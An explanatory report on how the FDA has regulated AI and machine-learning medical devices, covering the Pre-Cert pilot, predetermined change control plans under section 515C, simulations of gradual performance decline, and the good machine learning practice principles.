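# Background to the FDA Digital Health Advisory Committee: FDA policy on AI medical devices, 2019–2023

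## How the FDA reviews medical devices, and why learning software was a problem

The Digital Health Advisory Committee is a panel of outside experts that advises the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on digital technology in medicine, from wearable sensors to artificial intelligence (AI). The FDA announced the committee's creation on 11 October 2023. By then the agency had spent more than four years on the problem of regulating machine-learning software, which its device rules were not written to handle. Such software gets its behavior from training on data, and its maker can retrain it after the device is on sale.

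Under its founding notice, *Advisory Committee; Digital Health Committee; Establishment* (2023), the committee advises the FDA Commissioner on scientific and technical questions about digital health, including how to regulate the technology and how to use it in clinical trials. It cannot make decisions for the agency. FDA set up the committee with nine voting members, including the chair, and a two-year charter that the Commissioner could renew. Most FDA advisory committees help a single product center, often with a contested product. Jeff Shuren, then director of the center for devices, said the new committee would serve "the entire agency" on questions that cut across its centers, according to *FDA launches Digital Health Advisory Committee to address cross-cutting issues* (2023), a report from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory staff.

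In the notice, FDA also asked for public comment on fifteen possible topics. Several concern machine learning: AI in general, the regulation of AI-enabled devices, bias and health equity, the labeling of "opaque box" algorithms, and the monitoring of devices after sale, which appears twice. The others cover digital therapeutics (software that delivers treatment), virtual and augmented reality, wearables and remote monitoring, real-world data, patient-generated data, genetics, interoperability, decentralized trials, and the security of cloud software. FDA renewed the committee in October 2025 under a new *Charter of the Digital Health Advisory Committee*, which requires only two voting members and does not require a yearly meeting. The committee met in November 2024 and November 2025 to discuss generative AI, which produces text or images, and the second meeting was devoted to mental health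 devices.

### Device classes and routes to market

Congress created the present system in 1976. It sorts devices into three classes. *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) matches these to low, moderate and high risk. General controls apply to every device and require the maker to register with FDA, list the device, run a quality system and report adverse events. Most Class I devices need little more. Class II devices are also subject to special controls, which FDA writes for a particular type of device. Class III devices need premarket approval.

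A maker can obtain marketing authorization, which is FDA's permission to sell a device, by three routes. Most moderate-risk devices take the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, an earlier device already legally on the market. FDA compares the two on intended use, technology and test results. If a low- or moderate-risk device is of a new kind and has no predicate, its maker can request a De Novo grant, and the device can then serve as a predicate for later ones. Premarket approval, the most demanding route, requires clinical evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. Most AI-enabled devices have been placed in Class II, the moderate-risk class, and have gone through 510(k).

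### Which software is a device

Software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease, whether it runs on a hospital server or a phone. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators, defines "software as a medical device" as software that serves such a purpose without being part of a hardware device. The group's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) excludes software that drives a hardware device. The term therefore covers a phone app that checks a photographed mole for cancer, but not the program that runs an infusion pump, which FDA regulates as part of the pump.

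The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took several kinds of software out of the device definition altogether:

- software for the administration of a health care facility;
- software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has no connection with disease;
- electronic patient records;
- software that only transfers, stores, converts or displays certain data and results;
- some clinical decision support, meaning software that gives recommendations to a health professional.

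The last exclusion is the hardest to apply. Among other conditions, the professional must be able to review the basis of the recommendation independently. A program that suggests a drug dose and shows the guideline and laboratory values behind it may be exempt from FDA review. A model that suggests the same dose on a basis the physician cannot inspect does not meet the condition, and many machine-learning models are of this kind. The FDA has recently loosened its guidance on both wellness products and decision support, a change that the Congressional Research Service calls "somewhat deregulatory".

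### The international risk grid

IMDRF also proposed a way to rank medical software by risk, which FDA used in its 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. The ranking combines the seriousness of the patient's condition with the importance of the software's output to the medical decision. Output used to "treat or diagnose" leads to immediate or near-term action. Output that "drives" clinical management helps with a diagnosis, sorts patients by urgency or guides the next test. Output that "informs" clinical management adds to what the clinician knows without guiding the next step.

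| What the output does | Non-serious condition | Serious condition | Critical condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs management | I | I | II |
| Drives management | I | II | III |
| Treats or diagnoses | II | III | IV |

Software that diagnoses stroke from a brain scan belongs in category IV, the highest, because stroke is a critical condition and the software diagnoses it. If the maker sells the same algorithm only to move suspicious scans to the top of a radiologist's list, the product drops to category III, because triage counts as driving clinical management.

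These categories are separate from FDA's device classes. There are four categories and three classes, and IMDRF stated that its framework "is not a regulatory classification". A product in category III may well be a Class II device that needs only a 510(k).

IMDRF (2025) built on the grid with a longer list of features to consider, and FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI has two similar axes. According to the law firm Covington (2026), one axis is how strongly the software directs the user or acts by itself, and the other is what happens if its output is wrong.

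The 2014 IMDRF grid does not account for continued learning, the property that gave FDA the most trouble. IMDRF decided that a product's technological characteristics would not affect its category, so an algorithm that keeps learning falls in the same category as a fixed one.

### Locked and adaptive algorithms

FDA used a second scale for that property. A locked algorithm gives the same output each time for the same input, and it does not change with use. FDA gave look-up tables, decision trees and complex classifiers as examples. A neural network, which is one kind of complex classifier, is locked if its maker froze it before sale, even if it learned from a million scans. An adaptive algorithm changes its behavior through a defined learning process with two stages. It first learns, for instance from new cases added to its training data, and then an update puts the new version into use.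 The same scan may get different results before and after the update.

If the maker of the stroke software retrains it every quarter, FDA's definitions do not settle whether the algorithm is locked or adaptive. From January to March it is locked, since a given scan produces the same answer on any day, but the new version in April may give a different answer for that scan. FDA allowed that locked algorithms may have "manual processes for updates", which could include quarterly retraining. But it also described adaptive algorithms as changing through a process that is "possibly fully automated", which leaves room for a process that involves people, such as a fixed quarterly routine. The sensible reading is that "locked" describes a single version and "adaptive" describes how one version replaces the next. FDA itself spoke of a spectrum. Whether anyone tests the April version before it reads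 a scan matters more to a patient than which label applies.

Generative AI also fits the definition poorly. HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) notes that such systems can give different responses to similar inputs. Many of them pick their words partly at random, so even a frozen model, which does not change with use, can fail the requirement that the same input always produce the same output.

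AI medical devices on the market today are generally locked after authorization, according to *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for managing updates to medical AI. The FDA described much the same situation in 2019. The Congressional Research Service found no authorized generative AI devices as of June 2026.

### Why a retrained algorithm goes back for review

The FDA reviews a device at one point in time and assumes it will stay largely the same. A federal regulation, 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), requires the maker to file a new 510(k) before making a major change to the device's intended use, or any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains how the FDA interprets this requirement for software.

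The maker first considers the purpose of the change. If it retrained the algorithm to improve clinical outcomes significantly, it likely needs a new 510(k), regardless of the update's other features. Makers usually retrain to catch more strokes, so many updates would likely need a new 510(k) for this reason alone.

If the maker has no such aim and only wants to refresh the data, it must still assess whether the update could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, "either positively or negatively". It also has to look for unintended consequences. Retraining can cause many of these, because it can change the algorithm's answer on any scan.

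If the assessment shows that a change needs a new 510(k), the maker may not distribute the new version until FDA clears it, and hospitals keep using the old version until then. A product with four significant updates a year would need four clearances a year. Similarly, the maker of a device with premarket approval must file a supplement for changes that affect safety or effectiveness.

FDA does not require premarket review for many software changes. Instead, the manufacturer tests and documents the change under its quality system and keeps the records for inspectors. Retraining that barely changes performance could be handled this way. But in 2019 FDA expected many changes to machine-learning software to involve retraining or a new architecture, and judged that these would be subject to premarket review under its guidance.

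The rule is an even worse fit for an algorithm that updates itself during use. It covers a device that is "about to be" changed, which assumes that someone knows of the change beforehand and can file. With continuous learning, there may be no one who knows of a change before it happens.

The old rule had some merit, because retraining does not reliably improve an algorithm, and its maker may not be the best judge of whether it has. Afdideh and colleagues retrained a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, under conditions that they had partly designed to disrupt it. Between two successive versions, the model's sensitivity, the share of true cases it caught, fell from 0.81 to 0.70, while its specificity, the share of patients without sepsis it correctly ruled out, rose from 0.88 to 0.95. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the harm of a missed case compares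 with the harm of a false alarm, and a regulator has good reason to want a say in that judgment. But the cost of complying with the rule discouraged useful updates as well as harmful ones.

### The Software Precertification pilot

FDA had already begun testing another approach in July 2017, when it launched the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot. The pilot was based on the idea that a company with sound methods tends to make sound software. FDA would first assess the company, then decide whether each product needed premarket review, shorten the review for those that did, and monitor how products performed in ordinary use (FDA Law Blog, *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*, 2022). A precertified company could release new versions faster.

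The pilot ran for five years with nine companies. FDA's report *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) acknowledges that the agency could test little. FDA limited the pilot to nine companies because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires White House approval before an agency asks ten or more parties the same questions. FDA reworked old submissions to see whether an appraisal of the company could replace some of the usual software documents. It also planned to compare the ordinary review of new De Novo requests with mock files in the Pre-Cert style, but it found few suitable devices. Using De Novo requests also created a problem, because any special controls that FDA wrote for a participant's device would apply to later equivalent devices, including those from companies that had never joined the pilot. FDA also could not require participants to provide information beyond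 what the law already required.

The appraisals taught FDA a fair amount about how software companies work. FDA collected 250 indicators and measures of performance and sorted them into nine groups, such as complaints, defects, security and rollbacks (returns to an earlier version). But it had started without fixed criteria, to keep the design open, and the results were not specific enough to support regulatory decisions. Medium-length summaries of an appraisal raised more questions for reviewers than they answered. Reviewers could work with either a bare statement that the company had passed or the full report.

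FDA concluded in September 2022 that the approach was "not practical to implement under our current statutory and regulatory authorities". It wanted Congress to create a new route to supplement the existing ones. A commentator who spoke to RAPS thought the agency had wanted a manufacturing-practice regulation "on steroids", with more power to demand data once devices were on sale.

FDA's conclusion is mostly about the legal obstacle, but the agency also found a problem that changing the law would not fix. For moderate-risk devices as a whole, appraising the company could not replace reviewing each device's clinical performance and cybersecurity. FDA could not yet identify even which low-risk devices might go to market on an appraisal alone. These limits matter especially for retrained algorithms, where the open question is nearly always clinical performance, because even a well-run company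 can release an update that misses strokes the previous version caught.

FDA has since tried again to replace some premarket review with evidence collected later, this time device by device. In July 2026, it named Dexcom as the first participant in a pilot that exempts selected devices from certain premarket requirements while their makers collect real-world data through Medicare, the federal health insurance program (Reuter, 2026, *FDA names Dexcom as first participant in digital health pilot*).

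## Changes agreed in advance: from the 2019 discussion paper to law

While the Precertification pilot was running, FDA proposed another way to spare makers a new review for every significant update. In its April 2019 discussion paper, FDA suggested that a maker could describe future changes when first applying for marketing authorization. The agency would review this "predetermined change control plan" with the device, and changes that stayed within the plan would need no further submission.

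The paper had no legal force. FDA published it to collect comments before writing a draft guidance, and warned that the approach "may require additional statutory authority to implement fully". However, the agency had already tried reviewing such plans in De Novo requests for several genetic sequencing tests.

### What a plan contains

FDA sorted changes to machine-learning software into three types. A performance change makes the software better at the same job with the same kind of data, for instance after retraining on more mammograms. An input change lets it use different data, such as scans from another manufacturer's CT machine, or blood-oxygen readings in a product that had relied on heart rate. A change related to intended use alters the role of the software's output or the patients it is meant for, for example when a score that helped with a diagnosis becomes the diagnosis, or when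 a product for adults is extended to children. One update can belong to more than one type.

The plan itself has two parts. In the "pre-specifications" the maker states what will change, and so draws a "region of potential changes" around the original device. In the "algorithm change protocol" it states how it will make and check those changes. FDA proposed four components for the protocol:

- **Data management:** how the maker collects new data, decides which cases to use, establishes the correct answer for each case, and keeps test data apart from training data.
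- **Retraining:** what the retraining is for, which parts of the algorithm it may alter, and what result triggers a full evaluation.
- **Performance evaluation:** how often the maker evaluates a new version, with what measures and statistics, what targets the version must reach, and whether clinicians take part in the test.
- **Update procedures:** how the maker releases a version and tells users about it, and whether every hospital gets the same one.

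If a change fits the plan, the maker records it and releases the new version. If the change does not fit but the intended use stays the same, FDA might conduct a "focused review" of a revised plan. A change beyond the authorized intended use needs a new submission.

### Three hypothetical devices

FDA illustrated the proposal with three hypothetical products. One is an intensive-care alarm that reads heart, blood-pressure and blood-oxygen signals and sounds when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan includes reducing false alarms without losing sensitivity. In one scenario, the maker retrains the alarm, tests it on independent data and finds fewer false alarms at the same sensitivity, so the maker may release the new version without further review. In another, retraining improves neither measure, but the maker notices that the new version can predict instability 15 minutes before it begins.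 The existing plan does not allow the maker to sell the alarm as a predictor, because the agreed tests were not designed to assess predictions and a prediction means something different to the staff who hear the alarm.

Another product is a phone app that describes skin lesions to dermatologists. Its maker can add support for two phone models because their cameras meet the criteria set in the plan. It cannot offer the app to patients to tell them whether to see a dermatologist, because neither part of the plan dealt with the risks of use by laypeople.

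The last product checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious films up the radiologist's list. Once it reaches an agreed level of accuracy, it may also alert nurses to the cases it flags with the highest confidence. The maker may not add pneumonia detection, even though the development and testing would be much the same. Detecting pneumonia is a different clinical task and needs its own reference standard, the set of correct answers the maker tests the software against.

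A change of any type passes if the plan names it and the agreed protocol can test it. Alerting nurses is a change related to intended use, but it passes because the maker had listed it and set a threshold. The early warning of instability fails because nobody had planned for it, even though it might well help patients.

FDA also limited what a plan could include. The maker of software that tracks scar healing could not use a plan to make it detect melanoma, because the risk to patients would be much greater.

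### The argument for reviewing the plan

FDA's case rests on four premises:

1. Machine-learning software can improve after sale if its maker retrains it on new data.
2. Under the existing rule, many such updates need a new review, which slows them down or discourages them.
3. A maker can state before sale which changes it expects and which tests would show that they are safe.
4. A version that passes those tests is about as trustworthy as one that FDA has reviewed itself.

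If all four hold, FDA can review the plan once and leave the maker to carry it out. The objections are that FDA may lack the legal power to do so, that a version that has passed may still not be trustworthy, and that the maker may not be able to foresee what will matter.

### Legal authority: section 515C

Congress addressed the legal objection in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 U.S.C. § 360e–4). Under this section, a change consistent with an accepted plan does not require a new 510(k) or, for a device with premarket approval, a supplement. The section applies to hardware as well as software.

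FDA may accept a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a maker cannot sell a stroke detector that misses too many strokes on the promise that retraining will fix it. A cleared device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. FDA may set performance requirements for the changes. It may also require labeling that stays adequate as the device changes, and notification if the device does not function as intended under the plan.

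Section 515C also restricts the choice of predicate, the existing device with which a company compares its new one. If the predicate has a plan, the company must use the version that FDA cleared or approved, before any planned changes. Without this restriction, a version that FDA had never examined could become the standard for the next company's product. The drawback is that a newcomer may only have to match an old version that the original maker has since improved.

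The law omitted some of the 2019 proposal. FDA had expected makers to report periodically on their updates and on how the software performed in ordinary use, and had noted that new reporting mechanisms might need legislation. Section 515C does not mention such reports. Congress has since told FDA to assess whether it needs more authority to oversee AI devices after deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service. The section also names only approved and cleared devices, although FDA's guidance accepts plans in De Novo requests too.

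### Gradual decline

A maker can follow its protocol and still end up with a worse product. Suppose a device starts with a sensitivity of 90%, and each update may lose up to one percentage point compared with the previous version. Ten updates could each pass and together lower sensitivity to 80%. Among 1,000 patients with the disease, the device would then miss 200 instead of 100. If the maker had to compare each update with the original version instead, sensitivity could not fall below 89%, barring testing errors.

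Statisticians know this problem from drug trials as "bio-creep". FDA's proposal had not specified how a protocol should decide whether to accept an update. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the problem for that proposal in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. In their simulations, a maker repeatedly proposes new versions of a program that sorts patients into those with and without a disease. An automatic rule accepts or rejects each version using fresh monitoring data. To pass, a version must be better than an earlier one on either sensitivity or specificity and no more than five points worse on the other. The rules differ in which earlier version they use.

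In one simulation, the researchers tried to provoke a decline over 200 rounds. Each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. The measure that got worse alternated, so accepting two updates in a row lowered both. In another simulation, which they considered more realistic, proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. They ran each simulation 50 times. The table gives the average sensitivity of the version in use at the end.

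| Rule for accepting an update | Proposals decline steadily | Proposals improve, then alternate |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last accepted version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every accepted version, with a limit on accumulated errors | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Only the strictest rule did well in both simulations. Comparing each new version with the previous one allowed a loss of more than seven points in the first simulation. Comparing each new version with the original prevented most of that loss, but in the second simulation it let the device lose much of what it had gained, because a new version could be far worse than the previous one and still beat a weak original.

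Stricter rules delay good updates, though the delay can be modest. When the simulated maker simply retrained on a growing pool of data, the device ended above 95% sensitivity under every rule that allowed updates. Average sensitivity over the whole run was 82.5% under the strictest rule, 84.0% when each update was compared with the last version, and 92.2% when every update was accepted without checks. A device that never changed stayed at 57.4%.

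These results show that a badly designed protocol can let performance decline. They are not evidence that real makers propose a long run of slightly worse versions, although Feng and colleagues give ordinary reasons why a maker might, such as wanting a cheaper model with fewer inputs. FDA also asked for performance targets in its proposal, and a fixed minimum would keep performance from falling below that level.

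A changing patient population is harder to handle. In a further simulation, the proposed versions were worse on average but looked better at certain times. The strictest rule then ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, against 77.3% for a device that was never updated. The researchers suggested that human experts might review the device fully every couple of years, with an automatic rule in between. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, later designed a rule that becomes more or less cautious as monitoring data arrive and can make the software withhold an answer. The rule limits average error if the population shifts only gradually and the maker can learn the correct answer for every monitored case. Hospitals often cannot supply those answers quickly.

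FDA also cannot count on its ordinary safety reports to detect a gradual loss of performance. Afdideh and colleagues point out that such a loss is not a reportable event, so it does not enter the agency's adverse event database.

### Changes nobody foresaw

Plans also cover only changes that the maker can describe in advance. The maker of the intensive-care alarm, for example, discovered the new version's most interesting property only after retraining. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an analysis of European proposals to adopt the same mechanism, makers of innovative AI devices often cannot anticipate their changes at the time of submission. FDA could reply that the limit is deliberate, because a plan covering changes that nobody had described would give the agency nothing definite to review.

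Sara Gerke and colleagues made a broader criticism in 2020, in *The need for a system view*. They argued that FDA should assess the whole system in which people use the software, because its results depend on more than the algorithm. The maker of the feeding-tube reader, for example, can show that its alerts are accurate, but patients benefit only if a nurse is free to respond and trusts the alert. The same version could help patients in one hospital and only add unhelpful alerts in another.

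The criticism is sound, but FDA has limited means to act on it because the agency regulates products and does not run hospitals or set their staffing. Gerke and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty. The 2019 protocol partly addressed their concern by including tests with clinicians where appropriate. Such tests could show that nurses ignore an alert, but only at participating hospitals.

### From draft to final guidance

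FDA promised draft guidance in its 2021 Action Plan and issued it in April 2023, four months after section 515C became law. In October 2023, FDA and its counterparts in Canada and the United Kingdom published five joint principles for change plans. A plan should be focused and bounded, based on risk, supported by evidence, transparent, and designed with the product's whole life in mind. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the regulators expected the planned changes to be clearly defined and verifiable, and to stay within the device's original intended use.

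FDA issued the final guidance on 4 December 2024. In a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA staff explained that most public comments on the draft had asked for clarification. The policy stayed much the same. FDA widened the scope from machine learning to AI in general and kept the draft's three-part plan. The first part, a description of modifications, replaces the pre-specifications of 2019, and the second, a modification protocol, replaces the algorithm change protocol. The third, an impact assessment, sets out the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. It should explain why the modified device will remain as safe and effective as the version without the changes. This comparison protects against the device becoming worse than the original but, as the simulations show, does not by itself protect later gains.

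Plans remain optional, and a maker can still file a new submission for each significant change. A maker that has a plan must follow its methods and meet its performance criteria. If an update listed in the plan does not meet the criteria, the maker uses the ordinary rules to decide whether it needs a new submission. Each plan applies to one authorized version of the device. If the maker changes the device significantly outside the plan, it must establish the plan again in the submission for the modified device.

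FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which keeps the three parts and covers 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval submissions. Its recommendations are not binding. A separate draft from August 2024 covers plans for all kinds of devices, and FDA listed finishing it among its priorities for 2026, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *AI as health care*. Similarly, the European Union's AI Act does not require a new assessment for changes that a provider defined at its first one, and IMDRF has completed a document on how regulators can adopt change plans, as described in RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

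### Plans in use

FDA accepted a plan for future modifications to an AI device well before Congress passed section 515C. In February 2020, the agency granted a De Novo request for Caption Guidance, software that helps users take ultrasound images of the heart. FDA later singled out the device because its maker had included such a plan.

Imvaria's Fibresolve, a more recent case, analyzes chest CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. FDA authorized it in 2024 together with a change plan. Version 1 used only the scan. Under the plan, Imvaria made version 2, which adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can forcibly breathe out after a full breath). If any of these is missing, the software uses version 1.

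*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), which has authors from Imvaria, tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%, which means version 2 found three more people with the disease and raised three fewer false alarms. The difference was not statistically significant, and the two versions agreed on 96.7% of cases. Among patients whose lung function was still good, both versions found only 11.8% of those with the disease.

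However, the plan required version 2 only to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity and to be no more than ten percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure. Ten points of sensitivity is a generous allowance, about a quarter of the cases that version 1 catches. Comparing version 2 with the authorized version guards against the slow slide described above. But the 300 patients had also been in the study that supported the original authorization. No patient in the test set was used for training, yet if a maker keeps checking new versions against the same patients, one may eventually pass by luck. FDA had raised this risk in 2019, when it asked for safeguards wherever a maker reuses test data.

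Few makers have taken up the option. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, looked at 794 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025 and found plans for 43 of them, or 5.4%. They saw a possible "missed opportunity" to improve devices and concluded that unidentified barriers remain, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Timing may be part of the reason, since the final guidance came out only in December 2024. Some makers may also have little use for a plan because they don't intend to make significant changes.

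Adoption of these plans has picked up in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review of FDA's records through April 2026, identified 34 radiology AI devices with plans, 22 of them cleared in 2025. FDA recently refused a petition to exempt computer-aided detection software from 510(k) review, so a plan remains the main way for makers of this software to avoid repeated submissions.

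The public learns only part of what the plans contain. Of the 43 devices that Dabek and colleagues found, 90% had public information on the list of changes, but only 72% on the impact assessment. In the radiology review, the public summaries contained no arrangements for continuous monitoring and no performance thresholds for retraining, so a hospital reading them cannot tell how far performance may fall before the maker has to act.

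## Good machine learning practice and the 2021 Action Plan

FDA asked the public eighteen questions in its 2019 discussion paper and received hundreds of replies, which covered change plans and other subjects. The agency responded in January 2021 with its *AI/ML-Based Software as a Medical Device Action Plan*, which has five parts, each addressing one group of comments.

| Part | What commenters wanted | What FDA promised | What followed |
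|---|---|---|---|
| Change plans | More detail on the content of a plan, the types of change it may cover, and the "focused review" | Draft guidance, with 2021 as the goal | Draft in April 2023, final guidance in December 2024 |
| Good machine learning practice | One agreed set of practices in place of many separate efforts | More work with standards bodies and other groups | Ten joint principles in October 2021, an IMDRF version in January 2025 |
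| Transparency to users | Clear descriptions of how a device works and how well | A public workshop on labeling | Workshop in October 2021, joint transparency principles in June 2024 |
| Bias and robustness | Better methods to detect and reduce bias | Support for research with universities | Recommendations on bias in draft guidance of January 2025 |
| Real-world performance | Clarity on who should measure what, and what FDA should receive | Voluntary pilots | A request for public comment in September 2025 |

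In the Action Plan, FDA set a date only for the draft guidance on change plans, and missed it by more than a year. This was also the only regulatory document it promised. That part of the plan has progressed the furthest, since both a law and a final guidance now cover change plans. For the other parts, FDA promised activities such as a workshop or a pilot, which it could complete without any manufacturer having to do anything differently.

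For transparency, commenters wanted manufacturers to describe the data used to train the algorithm, the relevance of its inputs, its logic where possible, the role of its output, and the evidence that it works. FDA planned to use the workshop to decide which of these facts to recommend for device labels. It had already asked patients at an October 2020 advisory committee meeting what affects their trust in AI devices.

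FDA was concerned that algorithms could learn bias from historical records, because health care has differed by race, ethnicity and income. If doctors ordered fewer follow-up scans for one group, for example, the records contain fewer confirmed cancers from that group, and a model may learn to rate the group's risk too low. FDA supported research on the problem with the University of California San Francisco, Stanford and Johns Hopkins. It has since adopted a definition of AI bias that covers more than unfairness between social groups. *From Bench to Bedside* (Solaiman, 2025) quotes the definition, which describes bias as a tendency to produce incorrect results "in a systematic, but sometimes unforeseeable way", for all of the intended patients or only some. A model that regularly misreads images from one brand of scanner is biased in this sense.

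### The ten principles

FDA used the term "good machine learning practice" for a set of best practices for handling data and for training, evaluating and documenting a model, and compared them to good software engineering. The name resembles "good manufacturing practice", the quality regulation that binds device makers, but good machine learning practice is not binding. On 27 October 2021, FDA, Health Canada and the United Kingdom's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) issued ten guiding principles for good machine learning practice, which fill a single page of FDA's *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development* (2021).

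Three of the principles concern data. Developers should train and test on data that represent the intended patients in age, sex, race, ethnicity and other relevant respects, with a sample large enough to generalize from. They should keep training and test data independent. They should establish the correct answers by the best available methods and understand the limits of those answers. For stroke software, this might mean having several specialists read each scan.

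On design, the regulators want people with different kinds of expertise to work on a device throughout its life, so that the team understands how the model will fit into clinical work. They expect sound software engineering, including cybersecurity, risk management and a record of why the team made its decisions. The model should also suit the available data. A large neural network trained on a few hundred scans may overfit, meaning that it memorizes those scans and does badly on new patients. Developers should base their performance goals on the clinical benefits and risks, so the target for a stroke detector should reflect how much worse a missed stroke is than a false alarm.

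Tests should follow a sound statistical plan and reproduce the conditions of clinical use. They should cover important patient subgroups and factors that could distort the result. If a person works with the model's output, the developer should focus on how well the person and the model perform together.

Users, whether clinicians or patients, should receive clear information suited to them. This includes the intended use, performance in relevant subgroups, the characteristics of the training and test data, acceptable inputs and known limitations. Developers should also tell users about updates, explain the basis of the model's decisions when they can, and give users a way to report concerns. This list includes most of what commenters had asked for.

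Finally, a deployed model should have "the capability to be monitored" in ordinary use, and a developer who retrains it should guard against overfitting, bias and loss of performance. A model can have this capability without anyone monitoring it.

### Independent data: one patient, one hospital

*Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs, 2023) calls it obvious that training and test data should stay separate. But the separation can fail even if no scan is in both sets. Suppose a developer has 1,000 chest scans, two from each of 500 patients, and picks 200 at random for testing. About 160 of the 200 will have a companion scan of the same patient in the training data. If both scans carry the same diagnosis, the model can score well by recognizing the patient's surgical clips or the shape of the ribs. This breaches the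 principle, which names patients as a source of dependence between the two sets. The developer should instead split the data by patient, so that all of a patient's scans go into the same set.

Separating training and test data by hospital is harder than separating them by patient. Even if no patient appears in both sets, scans from a single hospital share the same machines and the same radiologists' labeling habits. A model might learn that scans from the portable machine usually show serious disease, because staff take that machine to the sickest patients. This shortcut works on the test data but may fail at another hospital. The principle also mentions site factors, but it only requires the two sets to be "appropriately independent", and developers could reasonably disagree about what is appropriate.

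Many developers use cross-validation, in which they divide one dataset into equal parts, train on all but one, test on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. No scan is used for both training and testing in the same round, but all the scans come from one source. Hill (2024), in *AI in imaging*, cites a systematic review in which studies that tested on an independent dataset reported much lower accuracy than studies that used cross-validation, particularly with patients from the general community. The studies may have differed in other ways, but one would expect such a gap if models learn patterns specific to one hospital. Hill reads the principle as requiring independent test data rather than cross-validation.

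The right test depends on where the software will run. New patients from the same hospital are a fair test of a model that the hospital builds only for itself, but a company selling a model nationally needs results from hospitals that contributed nothing to training. This need for separate test hospitals can conflict with the principle on representative data. A developer with scans from only one rural hospital must either train on them and have no independent rural test, or save them for testing and train without rural data.

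The international version of the principles, IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), adds that the extent of external validation should be "proportionate to risk". A stroke detector would therefore need more external validation than software whose errors have less serious consequences. IMDRF did not say how many hospitals would be enough.

### An accurate model whose alerts clinicians ignore

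A sepsis alarm might catch 90% of cases and stay silent for 90% of patients without sepsis. Among 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have sepsis, it would raise 18 correct alerts and 98 false ones. Fewer than one alert in six would be right, and the staff would soon learn this. If they responded to only a third of the alerts, chosen more or less at random, they would act on alerts for 6 of the 20 patients with sepsis, or 30%, even though the model has a sensitivity of 90% when tested alone.

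Judging the human and the model as a team exposes this failure, but it doesn't imply that clinicians should obey every alert. Suppose instead that the staff dismiss 90 of the false alerts and only 2 of the correct ones. They ignore 92 of 116 alerts, or 79%, yet they respond to 16 of the 20 patients with sepsis and to only 8 false alarms. That team does better than one that answers every alert, unless catching two more cases outweighs 90 needless responses. The number of ignored alerts is therefore a poor measure of the team's performance by itself. It is better to compare similar clinicians with and without the alarm and measure how many patients receive timely treatment, because some of the 20 would have received it anyway.

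The 2021 principle covers the problem only in general terms, emphasizing "the performance of the Human-AI team". The 2025 version requires assessment in the intended clinical workflow and mentions overreliance, the opposite error, in which clinicians trust the output too much. IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (April 2026) covers both errors. It lists dismissal of a device's output and alert fatigue as risks, and warns that such problems may develop over time and escape early testing. A study before sale, with attentive volunteers, could easily miss them. The developer would have to keep monitoring how clinicians use the alarm, which would require the hospital's cooperation.

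### Principles that bind no one

The main objection to the ten principles is that they are not binding. Clark and colleagues observe that they are "not presented as staunch requirements to follow", although developers have generally adopted them. Developers who try to follow the principles may also not know when they have done enough. The regulators call for a sample of "adequate size" but do not specify what size is adequate, and Hill notes that it is not always clear how to show compliance.

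The regulators could reply that they never meant the principles as a standard. FDA and its partners described them as a foundation for good machine learning practice and a way to identify areas where standards organizations could do the detailed work. On this view, the principles should be judged by whether that work has followed.

In 2022 the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US standards body, published a guide to applying ISO 14971, the established risk-management standard for medical devices, to machine learning. FDA recognized the guide as a consensus standard, so makers can cite it in their submissions. It lists hazards that older software standards do not properly cover, such as selection bias, overfitting and users' overconfidence in the device. Hill describes it as a detailed recipe for handling risk. The British Standards Institution later released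 its own edition. A developer who follows the guide will have looked for selection bias and documented its response, but will not necessarily have shown that the device works equally well in different groups of patients.

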